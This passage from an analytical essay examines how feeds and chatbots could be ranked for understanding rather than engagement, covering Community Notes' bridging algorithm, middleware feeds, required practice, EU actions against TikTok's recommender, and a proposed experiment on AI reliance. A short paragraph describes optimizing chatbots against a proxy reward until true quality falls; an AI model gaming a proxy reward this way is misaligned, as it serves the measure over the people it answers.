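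Another option is to rank by agreement between people who usually disagree. X does this in Community Notes, where users write notes to add context to misleading posts and other users rate the notes. The algorithm fits an equation to the ratings:

Predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's general appeal + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

X's Community Notes algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from patterns in their past ratings, without asking about their politics. It puts a penalty on a note's general appeal score, so where possible it attributes ratings to the rater's viewpoint and the note's slant instead. A note therefore scores well on general appeal only if people with different viewpoints rate it helpful. X displays notes whose general appeal score is high enough.

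Suppose 90 of 100 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 10 have a viewpoint of −1. Note A pleases all 90 in the first group and none in the second. Note B pleases 63 of the 90 and 7 of the 10. A simple vote would favour A by 90 to 70. If we leave out the overall average, generosity and the penalty, A's ratings fit a general appeal of 0.5 and a slant of 0.5, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the first group and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the second. B pleases 70% of both groups, so it has a general appeal of 0.7 and no slant, and it ranks higher.

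The notes have measurable effects. In Twitter's own surveys in 2021 and 2022, people who saw a misleading post with a note were 20% to 40% less likely to agree with the post than people who saw it alone. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated in 2025, from about 40,000 posts, that a note cut reposts by 46% after it appeared but by only 12% over the post's whole life, which suggests that most of the sharing happened before the note appeared. Neither result shows what people knew weeks later.

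Agreement is also an imperfect guide to truth. If both sides believe the same false claim, a note correcting it is unlikely to get much support from either. Once notes matter enough, a group could also rate notes the way its opponents do for a while, so that the data shows its members as sharing the opposing viewpoint, and then vote together for a note it wants displayed.

These aims are still proxies, and even a better proxy can fail if the system optimizes it hard enough. In the best-of-n curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to chatbots, R = d(α − βd), a better proxy has a smaller β. With α = 4 and β = 1, true quality peaks at d = 2, with a gain of 4. Halving β moves the peak to d = 4 and doubles the gain to 8. But a company that keeps optimizing until d = 8 loses the entire gain. Replacing clicks with considered judgments may therefore delay the failure, but designers still need a separate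 measure of understanding to know when to stop.

### Letting users choose the ranking

A platform could let people choose their own aims instead of choosing a better aim for everyone. Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford University proposed in 2020 that independent companies, which they called middleware providers, should filter and rank what large platforms host. The social network Bluesky already lets users subscribe to feeds that other people have designed.

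In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a well-meaning platform, letting people choose who ranks their feed could help because they would choose before temptation arises. Someone who knows they watch too much gossip could pick a provider that leaves it out. But providers would compete for subscribers, who can't easily tell which feed leaves them better informed. A provider that made people feel well informed might attract more subscribers than one that taught them more.

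Few people may choose a feed at all. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), its main law on online platforms, requires very large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. An unnamed official put the share of TikTok users who select it at 0.2%, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026), an Armenian news report. This is weak evidence against middleware, because a feed with no personalization is a poor substitute for one that another company has personalized well. But it does suggest that a platform's default feed will matter more than the alternatives it offers.

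### Practice, sources and separate systems

People can also keep a powerful system and change how they use it. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), which models the effects of relying on AI, distinguishes what people can do unaided from work they produce with AI but "could not independently reproduce, verify, or correct". In that model, people reduce the debt through deliberate practice, such as working out a result by hand or taking a test without AI. They add no debt when they use AI only as a tutor or checker and still have to reason for themselves.

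Required practice does surprisingly well in the depletion model. Acemoglu and colleagues mention that minimum years of medical training can set a floor under learning, but the policy they analyse changes only the advice. Adding a required level of effort to the worked example gives these long-run results:

| Policy | Effort | Public precision | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice of precision 5, no policy | 0.005 | 0.7 | 0.59 |
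| Advice capped at 1.5 | 0.061 | 2.4 | 0.78 |
| Advice of precision 5, about a quarter of pre-AI effort required | 0.050 | 2.2 | 0.84 |
| Advice of precision 5, all pre-AI effort required | 0.192 | 4.0 | 0.92 |

Requiring people to put in even a quarter of their old effort works better than the best cap, because they keep the accurate advice and still add to public knowledge. The calculation assumes that required work teaches as much as voluntary work. Some people will do the exercises without trying to learn, or have AI do them, so an employer or licensing body would have to test people without AI.

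Experiments suggest that designs that make people think can reduce misplaced trust, but people dislike them. In a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, people followed wrong AI advice less often when the design made them think first, for example by having them decide before seeing the advice. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a company that optimized for satisfaction would probably drop those designs. Prompting students to think also seems to help learning, since the tutor that gave hints avoided most of the harm done by the chatbot that gave answers.

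Telling users about uncertainty can help too. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of an AI system. When the AI began its answers with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. The impersonal "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. Such wording helps only if the system sounds unsure about the answers that are most likely to be wrong. It can also backfire, as when readers became more inclined to believe false headlines that an AI fact-checker had called uncertain. Citations can mislead in a similar way, because they make an answer look checked even if the cited works don't exist.

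Separate systems might limit the damage when sources adapt to one dominant system or when its mistakes feed back into its training data. Acemoglu and colleagues find in their model of aggregation that local, topic-specific systems improve learning where a single global one makes it worse on at least one topic. This result is compatible with the depletion model, in which communities do better by pooling knowledge widely, if designers divide systems by subject rather than by community. For example, a single nursing system could pool knowledge from nurses everywhere, which a separate system for each hospital would not do.

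### What European regulators have done

By late 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, was using the DSA to challenge the design of recommender systems directly. Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess the risks their systems create and take effective measures against them (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). In February the Commission made a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalized recommendations, broke the law. It was concerned that constant new content could put people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July it made a similar preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram, also covering scrolling, autoplay and personalized recommendations (Fakti.bg, *EU proposes measures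 to tackle dependence on social media*).

On 6 November the European Commission turned to TikTok's "For You" feed, which recommends more of one kind of video the more a user interacts with it. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* warns that endless videos about sadness, isolation or body image can harm mental health. TikTok has a "not interested" button, but the Commission found that the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to such explicit choices, according to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*.

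Suppose, for example, that each second of expected viewing adds 0.1 to a video's score, and pressing "not interested" subtracts 2 from the scores of similar videos. If a user presses it on one weight-loss video, another that they would watch for 40 seconds still scores 4 − 2 = 2. It ranks above a cooking video that they would watch for 15 seconds, which scores 1.5.

The Commission wants TikTok to "rely more on users' explicit preferences", stop using viewing time to recommend videos, make its controls easier to use, and test the algorithm regularly, according to Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*. These measures would mainly change the feed's aim. TikTok calls the Commission's findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can respond before the final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of TikTok's annual worldwide turnover. By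 early November the Commission had accused TikTok of breaking EU rules five times without fining it, mitk.am reports.

None of these cases is mainly about what people know. An official who was asked how rabbit holes contribute to radicalization told reporters that the investigation had focused on mental health because the evidence there was strongest. That seems a fair reading of the research, since the experiments on feeds have found little about knowledge. But the DSA requires platforms to assess risks to civic discourse, so better evidence about understanding could support a future case.

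The European Commission has also proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which it announced on 11 November in *Making your online experience fairer* (2026). The act would ban various manipulative designs and let people switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

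Critics think an off switch puts too much of the burden on users, an objection Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) makes on behalf of a digital rights group in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. According to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, the Social Democrats in the European Parliament want non-personalized recommendations by default, with addictive features only for people who ask for them. The 0.2% figure from TikTok supports their point about defaults. But a non-personalized default would resemble the chronological feeds that did not change political knowledge in the 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiment, so it might make people's use healthier without making them better informed.

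### A test for reversal

To find out whether a system is in reversal, researchers should hold its goal fixed, increase one kind of power, and test what people can do later without the system. The experiment on ranking strength described earlier does this for feeds. For chatbots, researchers could vary accuracy by changing how many answers are correct while keeping their length and tone the same. They could vary convincingness by changing the tone while keeping the claims the same. They could vary the strength of optimization by having the chatbot draft 1, 4 or 16 replies and send the one that scores best on a fixed reward model.

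An experiment should test at least three levels of system power, because two can miss a peak in understanding between them. It should also include a group without the system, to show whether using it helps at all.

Suppose trainee accountants use one of three versions of a chatbot for six weeks to learn unfamiliar tax rules. Three months after they stop, they take a test without AI, say how confident they are in each answer, and look for mistakes in a set of worked cases. Half of the cases contain a planted error. The results might look like this:

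| Chatbot's accuracy | Test score | Average confidence | Planted errors caught | Correct cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62% | 65% | 60% | 15% |
| 90% | 66% | 74% | 50% | 14% |
| 98% | 61% | 80% | 30% | 10% |

Overconfidence, the gap between confidence and score, grows from 3 points to 8 and then 19. Error detection, measured as errors caught minus false alarms so that nobody does well by flagging everything, falls from 45 points to 36 and then 20. The step from 90% to 98% worsens all three measures. The step from 80% to 90% raises knowledge but worsens the other two, which a single combined score would hide. Researchers should say in advance how large a loss on each measure would matter.

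The delay matters because people tested immediately may just repeat answers they have recently read. It also gives participants time to recover skills or correct mistakes, so a loss that remains after three months is more worrying than one that appears on the last day. As in the ranking experiment, researchers should also test the people who quit.

Testing individuals would still miss harm that comes through other people. To detect it, researchers could give the strongest version of the chatbot to a few trainees in some firms and to every trainee in others. If trainees who had it did worse in the firms where everyone had it, the likely cause would be that their colleagues had less knowledge to share.
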